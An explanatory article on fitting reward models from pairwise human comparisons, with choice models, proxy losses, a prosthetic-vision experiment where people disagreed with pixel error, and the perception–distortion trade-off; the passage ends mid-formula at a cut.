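# Learning from pairwise human preferences when people do not optimise the stated proxy objective

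## Proxy losses, human comparisons and the models that connect them

Learning from pairwise human preferences teaches a computer system what people want without anyone having to write it down as a formula. A person looks at two outputs, such as two versions of a photograph or two answers to a question, and picks one. After many such choices, a program fits a numerical score that would explain them, and the designer then trains the system to produce outputs with high scores. Developers of language models use this method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its statistical core goes back to work on perception in the 1920s.

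Designers often use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For a system that reconstructs images, the usual proxy is some measure of pixel error. People choosing between two reconstructions often go by something other than this error, but designers often build and test systems on the assumption that people will pick the one with the lower error, apart from occasional slips. In a 2025 experiment with simulated prosthetic vision, participants made the same choice as an error-minimising program only about half the time. What a learner infers from such choices depends on the error measure, the assumed link between scores and choices, and the fitting procedure. All three are simple enough to work through by hand.

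### Pixel error

The mean squared error (MSE) compares two images of the same size. For each pixel one subtracts the reconstructed value y from the target value x and squares the result; the MSE is the average over all n pixels:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x − y)²

Engineers who work on compression often report the same information in decibels, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

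Here MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. A higher PSNR is better. When MAX is fixed, MSE and PSNR rank any set of reconstructions the same way. Compressed photographs with 8 bits per pixel typically reach 30 to 50 dB.

One example is a row of four pixels in which 0 is black and 1 is white. The target is (0, 0, 1, 0), a thin white line on a black background.

| Reconstruction | Pixels | Squared errors | MSE | PSNR |
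|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line, moved by one pixel | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 dB |
| Flat grey | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.5625, 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 7.3 dB |
| All black | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 6.0 dB |

The moved line counts as two errors, one where the line is missing and one where it should not be. The flat grey and plain black rows contain no line, yet both score better. Moving the line by two pixels instead of one would also give 0.5, because the formula does not measure how far the line has moved. In a row of any length n, the moved line has an MSE of 2/n and flat grey at 1/n has an MSE of (1 − 1/n)/n, so the line's error is always more than twice the grey's. Examples like this are one reason researchers build perceptual metrics, which are formulas or networks meant to predict how different two images look to people.

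### Why comparisons and not ratings

A designer who distrusts the formula can ask people directly, most obviously by having them rate each image, for example from 1 to 5. But raters use the scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that the scale can shift even when the same person repeats the task on another day. They cite LIVE, a popular set of distorted images with quality scores. Its creators collected the ratings in seven sessions, each with a single type of distortion, and then had to run eight more experiments to bring the sessions onto one scale. Averaging such ratings mixes image quality with how each rater uses the numbers, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*.

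In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two options and picks the better one, without having to score either on a scale. Zhao and colleagues asked the same experts to both score and compare the same Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, an index of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons also produce more judgements per painting, which could by itself make rankings more consistent, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for captions, and its participants also worked faster when comparing, but there were only eight of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge short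 clips of video games and simulated robots. The researchers found comparisons easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

A comparison shows which option people prefer, but not how good either one is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on computer-generated gestures, points out that raters will prefer a poor method to a very poor one by a wide margin. Similarly, Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" language model answer in a dataset may well be wrong, only less wrong than the alternative. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, because n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty paintings, for example, form 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues had their experts judge 612 of the pairs in each category of painting, then used the ratings on which the experts agreed best to map the resulting order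 onto a scale from 1 to 5.

### From scores to choice probabilities

To get from choices to scores, a learner needs a choice model, an assumed formula for the probability that a rater picks one option over another. The usual one in machine learning is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength p, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's share of the total:

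P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

It is more convenient to work with scores r that can take any value, positive or negative. Setting p = exp(r) turns the formula into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the rater picks A with probability 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference counts. One could add 100 to every score without changing a single prediction, which is the missing absolute level again, this time in the algebra.

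Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply the scores in the model by a coefficient β that describes how consistent the rater is. The rater almost always chooses the higher-scoring option when β is very large, and chooses either option with equal probability when β is zero. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the scores, because doubling β and halving every score leaves every choice probability unchanged.

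The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had arrived at a close relative in 1927, starting from a picture of perception. Suppose that each look at an option leaves an impression of its quality, and that these impressions scatter around a true value q in a bell curve of the same width for every option. The rater picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between two normally distributed quantities is itself normally distributed, so

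P(A over B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the spread of the difference, √2 times the spread of a single impression. The inverse of Φ, which turns an observed share of choices back into a distance, has the name probit, and the model is therefore often called the probit model. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set s to 1.4826. One unit of distance then corresponds to 75% of choices, halfway between guessing and certainty, and two units correspond to 91%.

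With scores rescaled to the same unit, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better option wins 90% of the time at a gap of two units. For pairs this close, the choice of model is a matter of taste. The predictions differ much only for very unequal pairs. At four units, the probit model predicts that the worse option wins three or four times in a thousand, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts about twelve.

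Both models estimate the size of a quality difference from how inconsistently raters choose. If every rater picks A, the observed share is 1 and the estimated difference is infinite, which cannot be right. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore advise experimenters to pair options close enough in quality that raters sometimes confuse them.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model fitted to comparisons that gives each option a score. In current practice it is usually a neural network that takes in the image or text and puts out one number. Training starts from scores that mean little and corrects them with a loss for each recorded comparison:

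loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predicted probability and the rater's choice. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B, so the model predicts A with probability 0.731. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. For each comparison, the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the option the rater did not pick. This is 0.27 after a choice of A and 0.73 after a choice of B, so surprising choices move the scores further.

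Suppose that 100 raters see this pair and 75 of them pick A. In training, those 75 choices raise A's score relative to the other option's, and the remaining 25 lower it. These effects cancel when the predicted probability of picking A is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. With many options, training balances these effects across all pairs at once. Because the network computes its scores from pixels or words, the comparisons also determine the scores of options that no rater saw.

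*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that, given enough data, minimising the loss recovers the raters' own scores, up to a constant added to all of them, if raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and every pair has some chance of coming up. Dumoulin and colleagues write that whether raters choose this way is an empirical question. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and the way raters actually choose is called misspecification.

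### Proxy, criterion and goal

The theorem guarantees recovery of the raters' scores, but not of the proxy objective or what the designer wanted. Distinguishing these requires two more terms. The rater's criterion is whatever the rater's choices actually track, and the designer's goal is what the system is meant to achieve.

Imagine a system that restores bad photographs of medicine labels so that patients can read the dose, which on this label is 3 mg. It offers three reconstructions:

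- Image A is slightly blurred all over. Every pixel is nearly right and the MSE is the lowest of the three, but nobody can tell whether the digit is a 3 or an 8.
- Image B is crisp, with natural-looking paper and ink. The system has filled in the digit as a clean 8. The MSE is a little higher than A's, since few pixels are far off.
- Image C shows the 3 in harsh, correct outline on an empty background. It is ugly and has by far the highest MSE.

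The proxy objective selects A. Raters asked which image looks best will mostly pick B. C best serves the goal, and B is the worst outcome because a patient who cannot read a label may ask someone, but one who misreads it will not. A reward model fitted to these raters' choices would rank B highest, and the fit would have no statistical flaw.

Better instructions would help only in part. If the question becomes "which label is easiest to read?", A is ruled out, but a wrong 8 is as easy to read as a correct 3, and a rater who can't see the original can't tell which is correct. A rater's criterion depends on the question, what the rater can see and the rater's own habits, and the designer controls only some of these.

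The faults in human comparisons do not make the proxy the safer choice. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons because a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the person wanted. Jeon and colleagues recommend treating even a reward that a designer has specified as only evidence about the reward the designer intended. Human choices are imperfect evidence about that intended reward too. A reward model also becomes a proxy objective once a designer trains a system against it, and Lambert describes it as one.

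### Noise and systematic divergence

Random noise is one of two ways that raters' choices can depart from a proxy. Suppose a rater judges images by MSE but is careless, and picks the one with the lower error 75% of the time. The 95% margin of error around the observed share is about ±15 percentage points after 30 comparisons of one pair, and about ±1.5 points after 3,000. With enough comparisons, the mistakes average out and the scores rank the images in the same order as MSE.

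Now suppose the rater looks at the four-pixel row and picks the moved line over flat grey 75% of the time. The arithmetic is the same, and the estimate still narrows as more data come in, but it narrows around a score difference of 1.10 in favour of the image with the higher error. This is systematic divergence, in which the choices depart from the proxy in a consistent direction.

Adjusting the noise in the choice model does not help here. A designer who believes that raters follow MSE can use the negative MSE as the score and lower β to allow for more slips. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the answer. A score difference of 1 then gives a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.73, and no difference, however large, gives more than 0.95. Both adjustments move probabilities towards one half but never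 past it, so the grey row remains the predicted favourite.

A rater's rate of agreement with the proxy does not show whether the rater departs from it randomly or systematically. A rater who tosses a coin agrees with MSE on about 50% of pairs. So does a rater who consistently follows MSE on half the pairs and reverses it on the other half, but this second rater's choices are informative. Showing the same pairs again distinguishes the two raters, because only the coin-tosser will change some answers.

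Repeated comparisons from different people are harder to interpret. Dumoulin and colleagues give the example of two customers who compare coffees at various temperatures, one of whom loves iced coffee and the other hot. If the records leave out who made which choice, many pairs are close to evenly split, as they would be if the customers had no opinion. A reward model that assumes a single rater then favours lukewarm coffee, which neither customer likes, and more comparisons from the same two people will not correct this.

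## An experiment with simulated prosthetic vision

Some blind people have an implant that stimulates the surviving cells of their visual system with small electric currents. One type, the epiretinal implant, is a grid of electrodes on the inner surface of the retina. A pulse from an electrode makes the user see a spot of light, called a phosphene, and the designers hope to compose pictures from many of these spots. But the current also activates nerve fibres that run past the electrode, which stretches the phosphene into a streak. The same pulse can also look very different to two users. Each device therefore needs tuning to its user, who is the only person who can see the result.

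In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this tuning with pairwise comparisons. They tested it on simulated patients, programs that usually picked the image with the lower error. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) replaced those programs with people looking at a monitor. A simulator produced the images, so the researchers could compute the error of every option and compare each person's choice with the simulated patient's.

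### The phosphene model

The method starts from a forward model, a program that predicts what a particular user will see when the implant delivers a particular stimulus. Granley and colleagues simulated an implant with 225 electrodes in a 15 × 15 grid. Each electrode has its own pulse amplitude, frequency and duration, so one stimulus consists of 675 numbers. For every electrode the model draws a blob of light that fades outwards in a bell curve. Four formulas determine how the blob looks:

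brightness = a₀ · amplitude^a₁ + a₂ · frequency

size = ρ · a₃ · amplitude

elongation = λ · (pulse duration / 0.45)^a₄

orientation = ω · (angle of the nerve fibres under the electrode)

The model then adds the blobs together into an image of 49 × 49 pixels.

The stimulus supplies the amplitude, frequency and duration, and the other symbols describe the user. The user's average phosphene size is ρ, and the average elongation is λ, which runs from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long streak. ω scales the orientation, and a₀ to a₄ describe how the phosphenes change with the stimulus. Two more parameters locate the optic disc, where the nerve fibres leave the eye, because the course of the fibres depends on its position. The last three give the implant's horizontal position, vertical position and rotation. Together, these 13 parameters are written as φ. Granley and colleagues chose ranges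 that cover all the patients observed so far. The range for ρ, for instance, is 1.5 to 8, so one user's phosphenes can be more than five times as large as another's.

### From picture to stimulus

The implant needs the reverse calculation, from a desired picture to a stimulus. Existing retinal implants use what the researchers call a naive encoder. It shrinks the picture to the resolution of the electrode grid and sets each electrode's amplitude from the grey value at its position, as if electrodes were pixels.

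Granley and colleagues trained a neural network to do better. Their encoder takes in a target picture and a set of user parameters φ, and puts out the 675 numbers. The targets were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. At each training step, a program drew random digits and random values of φ, the encoder produced the stimuli, and the phosphene model computed the images that would result. Training then adjusted the encoder to reduce this loss:

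d = (1/n) · (‖t − t̂‖² + c · ‖v(t) − v(t̂)‖²)

Here t is the target, t̂ the predicted image and n the number of pixels. The first term of the proxy objective is the ordinary MSE. The second, weighted by c = 0.000025, is a simple perceptual metric that compares how VGG19, a network for classifying photographs, responds to the two images. Granley and colleagues included it to capture higher-level differences that pixel error misses.

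When the encoder received the user's true parameters, the loss on new digits was 0.05, and a separate classifier recognised 95.6% of the resulting images. The naive encoder had a loss of 5.68, and the classifier recognised 51% of its images.

### Learning from duels

Nobody knows the true φ of a new patient, and a wrong guess spoils the picture. Granley and colleagues estimate it by preferential Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of a system from a small number of pairwise comparisons. They call each comparison a duel, and it has four steps:

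1. The program picks two candidate settings, φ₁ and φ₂.
2. The encoder computes a stimulus for the same target digit under each setting.
3. The user sees the two results and picks one.
4. The program updates its estimate of which settings the user prefers, and picks the next pair.

The estimate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The unknown function is g, which gives every setting a score, and the program tracks the expected score of each setting and the uncertainty around it. The program assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so when the user picks the result of φ₁, the expected score rises for φ₁ and its neighbours and falls for φ₂ and its neighbours. This lets a few dozen duels cover a space with 13 dimensions. Granley and colleagues fixed in advance how quickly the similarity fades with distance between settings, using 600 random duels from each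 of 10 other simulated patients.

The choice model is Thurstone's, with g as the quality score and a spread of 1.

For the next duel, the program takes as its "champion" the setting with the highest expected score. The "challenger" is the setting whose probability of beating the champion is most uncertain. Two settings can have the same average chance of winning but differ in this uncertainty. Suppose setting A is known to score exactly as high as the champion, so it would win 50% of the time. Setting B, in a region not yet tested, is equally likely to score 2 higher or 2 lower. B's chance of winning is then either 98% or 2%, which also averages 50%. The program picks B because a duel with A would provide no new information.

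After the last duel, the encoder uses the best setting found and can process any picture without further comparisons. The target digit changes from one duel to the next, so g describes how much a user likes a setting in general rather than a particular image. The user's influence is limited because both images in a duel come from an encoder that training has already fitted to d. The user's choices adjust only 13 numbers in the encoder's input, and the proxy objective determines everything else.

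### Simulated patients

Granley and colleagues drew 100 simulated patients at random from the parameter ranges. In each duel the program computed what the patient would see, using the patient's true φ, and measured the losses d₁ and d₂ of the two images. It then picked the first image with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d₂ − d₁) / w))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative loss as the score, and w sets the amount of noise. At the standard value of w, 0.01, the image with the lower loss is chosen 73% of the time when the losses differ by 0.01, and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.03. The researchers chose this value because human observers found the better image obvious when the difference exceeded 0.01.

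Personalisation improved the images for 99 of the 100 patients. The method started from random settings, gave good images after as few as 20 duels, and after about 75 came close to an encoder with the true parameters. The final loss averaged 0.071, and the classifier recognised 92% of the digits. Without personalisation, the same encoder, using either the midpoint of every parameter range or random values, had a loss between 0.25 and 1.1, and the classifier recognised between 58.6% and 78.3% of the digits.

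They then varied the noise, with 25 simulated patients at each level. They called a choice "random" if its probability lay between 0.35 and 0.65, which under the formula means the two losses differ by less than about 0.62 · w.

| Noise w | "Random" choices | Loss difference in these duels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 26% | below 0.003 | About as good as without noise |
| 0.01 | 38% | below 0.006 | About as good as without noise |
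| 0.02 | 48% | below 0.012 | About as good as without noise |
| 0.05 | two thirds | below 0.031 | Equal to the unpersonalised encoder or slightly better |

Schoinas and colleagues later described the method as still effective when patients chose randomly in two out of three trials. That description is generous, since personalisation brought little or no benefit at this noise level. The tests do show that the method tolerates a good deal of random error. But because all the noise was random, they could not show what happens when a user's choices diverge systematically from the loss.

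Two further tests became conditions of the experiment with people. In one, the encoder used thresholds (the currents at which phosphenes become visible) that were wrong by up to 300%. Personalisation still beat the unpersonalised encoder, and even beat an encoder with the patient's true parameters, so the best setting found this way need not describe the user's actual anatomy. In the other test, the patients' parameters lay outside the ranges used in training. Personalisation again performed better, though the images were worse than for ordinary patients.

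Granley and colleagues listed among their limitations the assumption that patients' preferences follow the loss. They were somewhat reassured by a 2022 study by two of them, Tristan Fauvel and Matthew Chalk, in which sighted people compared simulated phosphene images. The results suggested that the method still works when the designer's error measure doesn't match the user's preferences, but the study used a simpler, linear approximation of the phosphene model. Schoinas and colleagues overlook this study when they write that earlier evaluations relied entirely on simulated patients.

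### Seventeen sighted participants

Schoinas and colleagues recruited 17 students aged 18 to 21 and assigned each a random φ. Each student saw what the phosphene model predicts a patient with those parameters would see. The researchers tested the standard method, the version with wrong thresholds and the version with parameters outside the training range. In each condition, the students completed 60 duels to tune the encoder, with the two images randomly placed left and right. In a separate evaluation phase of 39 duels, they compared the tuned encoder with a baseline.

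The participants read a description of the target digit, such as "number eight", and picked which of two images matched it better. The researchers did not show the digit itself because they wanted participants to rely on their own idea of it. Each image had a number next to it for its brightness, because a monitor cannot reproduce the uncomfortably or even painfully bright phosphenes that stimulation can produce. A tutorial explained that 1 meant barely visible, 2 was ideal and higher values were increasingly too bright. The participants were to judge by both shape and brightness.

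| Condition | Preferred the personalised encoder | Mean log odds against the naive encoder | Equivalent share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 of 17 | −6.70 | 99.9% |
| Wrong thresholds | 17 of 17 | −4.57 | 99.0% |
| Outside the training range | 14 of 17 | −1.95 | 87.5% |

Negative log odds mean that participants preferred the personalised encoder. A value of −6.70 corresponds to odds of about 800 to 1, far more than 39 duels can establish directly, so it is best read as "almost always". The naive encoder is also a weak baseline, since it did so badly in the simulations. The unpersonalised encoder, which is the same network with average parameters, is a better comparison. Participants preferred the personalised version to this one as well, and the result was statistically significant in all three conditions. The benefit was largest for participants whose assigned phosphenes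 were large and elongated, because these cause the most distortion to correct.

The tuning went less well by the designers' own measure. The loss fell over the 60 duels but ended at 0.27 in the standard condition and at similar values in the other two, compared with 0.07 in the simulations. The participants' choices matched those of the simulated patient from 2023 in only about 50% of duels in every condition. Schoinas and colleagues conclude that the participants were not strictly optimising pixel-wise accuracy and took other perceptual or cognitive factors into account.

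### Comparing the two losses

Schoinas and colleagues call both figures mean squared error, but the 0.071 from 2023 is the value of d, which includes the network term. If the 0.27 is also a value of d, the two are directly comparable. If it is a plain MSE, the true gap is larger, because the network term can't be negative, so the participants' d would be at least 0.27 and the simulated patients' MSE at most 0.071. Either way, the participants' loss was almost four times as high or more, assuming that both studies used the same image size and brightness scale. A smaller mismatch is that the 2023 figure is an average over patients, while the 2025 figure appears to be a median.

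So the gap is real, but a different criterion is only one of several possible causes. The participants had 60 duels, but the simulated patients needed about 75 to come close to the best possible loss. The loss would also fall more slowly if participants chose carelessly, as it did in the noisiest simulations.

The decline in the loss is weak evidence that the participants cared about error. The method starts from random settings, where the loss is high, and the loss may fall simply because the method moves towards the middle of the parameter ranges. The final loss of 0.27 is close to 0.25, the lowest that Granley and colleagues reported for unpersonalised encoders in 2023. That figure probably belongs to the encoder with midpoint parameters, though they do not say so. If it does, and if it also holds for the 17 sets of parameters in the later experiment, the participants strongly preferred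 their personalised encoder to one with about the same loss. This would be better evidence of a separate criterion than the agreement rate, but Schoinas and colleagues do not report the loss of the unpersonalised encoder.

### Agreement of one half

The participants' later preferences make it unlikely that their earlier choices were random. Random choices would have led the program to arbitrary settings, which people would have little reason to prefer to the average ones. The choices must have carried information about something the participants liked.

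100% is not the right standard for comparison either, because the simulated patient answers partly at random and two runs of it would often disagree. The noise tests allow a rough estimate of how often. If the loss differences were spread similarly at each noise level, the table gives their distribution, with 26% of duels having a difference below 0.003, 38% below 0.006, and so on. With the standard noise of 0.01, this distribution implies that two runs would agree in about 67% to 77% of duels. If Schoinas and colleagues used the simulated patient's more probable answer instead of a random draw, a person who answered with the same randomness as the simulated patient would match it in about 73% to 82% of duels. The participants were well below both ranges. Each condition had 1,020 duels, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points if the duels are treated as independent.

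The selection of duels complicates this. The program picks challengers whose result it cannot yet predict from the participant's earlier answers. Once it has learned that a group of settings gives terrible images, it stops showing them, which removes the duels on which a person and an error-minimiser would agree most easily. Agreement on randomly chosen pairs might therefore well be higher than 50%. But the simulations selected their duels by the same rule, so the estimate of 67% to 77% already includes some of this effect. It can't include any difference between the duels produced by the participants' choices and those produced by the simulated patients' choices. If the two settings in each of the participants' duels were much closer in loss, the expected agreement would be lower.

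The result is also hard to reconcile with the observation used to choose w, that the better image is obvious once the losses differ by more than 0.01. The losses differed by more than this in about half of the simulated duels. If the participants had picked the image with the lower loss in all of these and guessed in the rest, they would have agreed with the simulated patient about 75% of the time.

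### What the participants could see

One reason for the disagreement may be that the participants and the simulated patient had different information. The simulated patient compared each image, pixel by pixel, with one particular handwritten 8, while the participants had only the words "number eight". A clear 8 that sits slightly too far to the left, or leans the other way, has a high pixel error for the same reason as the moved line in the four-pixel example, but someone who has not seen the target cannot tell that its position or slant is wrong. A wrong estimate of the implant's position or rotation would produce this kind of error. With these instructions, even a participant determined to minimise pixel error would have failed to do so in some duels.

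Brightness may be another reason the participants' choices did not follow the squared error. The squared error counts the full excess of every overly bright pixel, so a pixel of brightness 5 where the target has 2 adds 9, as much as nine pixels that are off by 1. On a monitor, very bright areas all look white, so the participants had to rely on the number beside the image to judge brightness. Some may have picked whichever number was closer to 2 and looked at the shape only to break ties. Others may have ignored the numbers. Both strategies fit the instructions, but neither weighs shape against brightness as the squared error does.

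These explanations are compatible with "perceptual or cognitive factors", but they concern this particular task more than human vision in general. The experiment cannot separate them, because every participant read the target in words and saw the brightness numbers, and Schoinas and colleagues report no repeated duels to show how consistent participants were. A participant may also have cared about pixel error and still agreed with the simulated patient only half the time, if other considerations outweighed it often enough. It would help to show half of the participants the target digit, or to remove the numbers for some of them. The existing records might also be enough to check whether brightness or legibility predicts the choices better than the loss does.

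### Replacing the pixel error

Schoinas and colleagues recommend that future work replace pixel-wise error with a loss that captures higher-level visual features. The simulated patient's loss already had a term meant to do this, but the participants still disagreed with that loss half the time. Adding some network features to the MSE is evidently not enough, although the weight or the type of feature may have been wrong.

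A study of retinal stimulation in animals suggests when the choice of measure matters. In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) recorded how individual cells in isolated macaque and rat retinas responded to current from 512 electrodes. Their algorithm sends a rapid series of small pulses, each chosen to bring an image reconstructed from the cells' predicted responses closer to the target. They usually measured closeness by squared error, but in one test they used structural similarity (SSIM), a perceptual metric that compares local patterns of light and dark. SSIM gave better reconstructions when the number of pulses was small, but the two measures gave similar results when it was unlimited.

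This makes sense, because an image with no error is perfect by any measure. The choice of measure matters only when some error has to remain, because it then determines which kind. Phosphene images always contain a lot of error, so the choice should matter there. But Shah and colleagues illustrate the comparison with only two target images, and no person judged the results. The reconstruction was also a mathematical substitute for how a brain would interpret the signals.

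### Volunteers with implants

The students in the 2025 experiment looked at still images on a screen, without the fading that real users experience. The few studies with implanted volunteers use electrodes in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, not the retina. None repeats the comparison with a simulated patient, but they show what happens when a blind person's own judgements guide the stimulation.

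Küçükoğlu, Soo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian optimization of cortical neuroprosthetic vision using perceptual feedback*, worked with a 27-year-old man who had been blind since a head injury. After each stimulus, he rated how well he saw the phosphenes, from 0 for nothing to 7 for "very very good", rather than comparing stimuli. The program adjusted the current on 40 electrodes, with at most 50 microamperes (µA) on each and 500 µA in total. It settled on stimuli that he rated highly after 230 trials, which took 20 minutes. The researchers estimated that his ratings were about 2.6 points higher than for randomly generated stimuli. Some of this difference may come from the order of the two runs. The random stimuli came second, when repeated stimulation may have dulled his perception or attention, and his ratings had already begun to fall during the first run.

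The program soon reached the 500 µA limit and stayed there. Higher currents make brighter phosphenes, and the volunteer mostly liked brighter ones, although he rated some poorly for being too bright. High current alone did not guarantee a high rating, since two random stimuli at or near the limit scored only 2. The program had also found effective electrodes. But the designers would have preferred less current, to avoid overstimulating the brain, and the ratings did not reflect this. Only the fixed limit kept the current down. Küçükoğlu and colleagues suggest adding low current as a second objective and replacing the ratings with pairwise choices. They also point out that the volunteer rated how well he saw the phosphenes, not whether they formed a recognisable picture, which is closer to a prosthesis's purpose.

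The retinal encoder also does not account for safety. *Fuzzing the brain*, a 2026 study that stress-tests such encoders, notes that the encoder was trained without explicit limits on stimulation. A sighted person comparing images on a screen cannot supply these limits either, because the screen does not show how much charge produced each image.

In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of neural encoding strategies for visual neuroprostheses*, a short conference abstract, Beyeler, Granley and colleagues (2025) also used pairwise choices, this time with a blind volunteer who had an implant. The volunteer judged the brightness of stimuli that differed in their timing but delivered the same current. The resulting patterns needed less charge than standard ones to produce a visible phosphene, though the abstract gives no figures. The question was much narrower than "which looks more like an eight?",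 and because the current was held constant, the volunteer's preference for brightness could not increase it.

The same group has since tried an approach that does not use preferences to choose the stimulus. In *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, published in *Neuron* in 2026, Jacob Granley, Pehuén Moure, Fabrizio Grani and colleagues used an implant that stimulates the visual cortex and records from it. They trained a network to predict the brain activity that a stimulus would cause, then searched for stimuli that would produce a chosen pattern of activity. These stimuli produced activity closer to the target than conventional stimuli did, and needed less current. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes the participant as a 27-year-old man who was blinded by a brain injury and received the implant in Elche, Spain, in 2024.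 He may be the same volunteer who gave the ratings, in which case the two studies together cover only one person.

The recorded activity was a better predictor than the stimulation settings of the shape, size, brightness and colour of the phosphenes he reported. Brain activity is therefore a promising replacement for pixel error, but it is still a proxy objective. Someone has to choose a target pattern of activity, and a pattern the implant reproduces accurately may not be the one the user would choose or find most useful.

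## Why people and pixel error disagree about images

The participants in the 2025 experiment could not see the digit that the error formula used as its target, which makes their disagreement with the formula hard to interpret. In other experiments, people can see the original photograph while they compare distorted versions, and their choices still differ from pixel error by an amount that depends heavily on the kind of distortion. One reason is that when the original is uncertain, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is a blur. Another is that people judge similarity by texture, shape and content, which a sum over separate pixels does not measure.

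### Why minimising squared error produces blur

Suppose a system has to restore a row of four pixels from a damaged copy, and the copy leaves two equally likely possibilities, a white line in the second pixel or a white line in the third. If the system outputs one of them, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), the mean squared error (MSE) is 0 when the guess is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, because two pixels are then wrong. The expected MSE is 0.25. If the system instead outputs the average of the two possibilities, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), two pixels are off by 0.5 in either case and the MSE is always 0.125. The grey smear has half the expected error of the sharp line, even though it is never correct.

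The same holds for any pixel whose true value x is uncertain. If x has mean m and variance v, the expected squared error of a guess g is

E[(x − g)²] = v + (g − m)²

Only the second term depends on the guess, and it is zero when g = m. The best prediction under MSE is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all originals that could have produced the damaged copy, weighted by their probability. This average is rarely sharp, even when the originals are. If the line could be in any of the four positions, the conditional mean is the flat grey row that had a lower error than the moved line in the earlier example.

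The system could instead draw one of the possible originals at random, according to their probabilities. Statisticians call this a sample from the posterior, the distribution of originals given the damaged copy. The guess then also has variance v, so the expected error is 2v, twice that of the conditional mean. Averaging reduces the error most when the possibilities are equally likely. If the line is in the second pixel with probability 0.9, the conditional mean (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) has an expected MSE of 0.045, only slightly lower than the 0.05 from always guessing the second pixel.

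*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows the effect on the same collection of handwritten digits that the retinal encoder used. Blau and Michaeli arranged 100 small images, mostly digits and some blanks, in a grid, added noise and computed the conditional mean. The restored digits were blurry, though every digit in the collection was sharp. Choosing the most probable original for each square avoids the averaging, but it turned more and more of the digits into blank squares as the noise increased, presumably because the blank was by far the most common single image.

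### The perception–distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli generalise this conflict by separating two properties of a restoration method. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and its original, by MSE or any other formula. Perceptual quality, in their sense, is how closely the restored images as a group resemble natural images as a group. One way to measure it is to mix real and restored images and ask how often the best possible judge could tell which kind an image is. The answer is

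success rate = ½ + ½ · TV

where TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions, runs from 0 to 1. A rate of 50% means that nobody can tell them apart.

| Output for the ambiguous line | Expected MSE | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The average, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 100% |
| Partly committed, (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0) or the reverse, at random | 0.156 | 100% |
| Always the line in the second pixel | 0.25 | 75% |
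| The line in either position, at random | 0.25 | 50% |

Blau and Michaeli prove that as the permitted distortion falls, the best perceptual quality any method can reach can only stay the same or get worse. The proof does not depend on the distortion formula, so it covers perceptual metrics as well as MSE. For MSE, they also show that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum error, a loss of 3 dB in PSNR, because sampling from the posterior reproduces the distribution of natural images perfectly at that level of error.

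Blau and Michaeli had left open the exact shape of the trade-off, which is the subject of *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021). The solution covers squared error combined with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the restored images would have to move, pixel value by pixel value, to become a set of natural ones. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), it is

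D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

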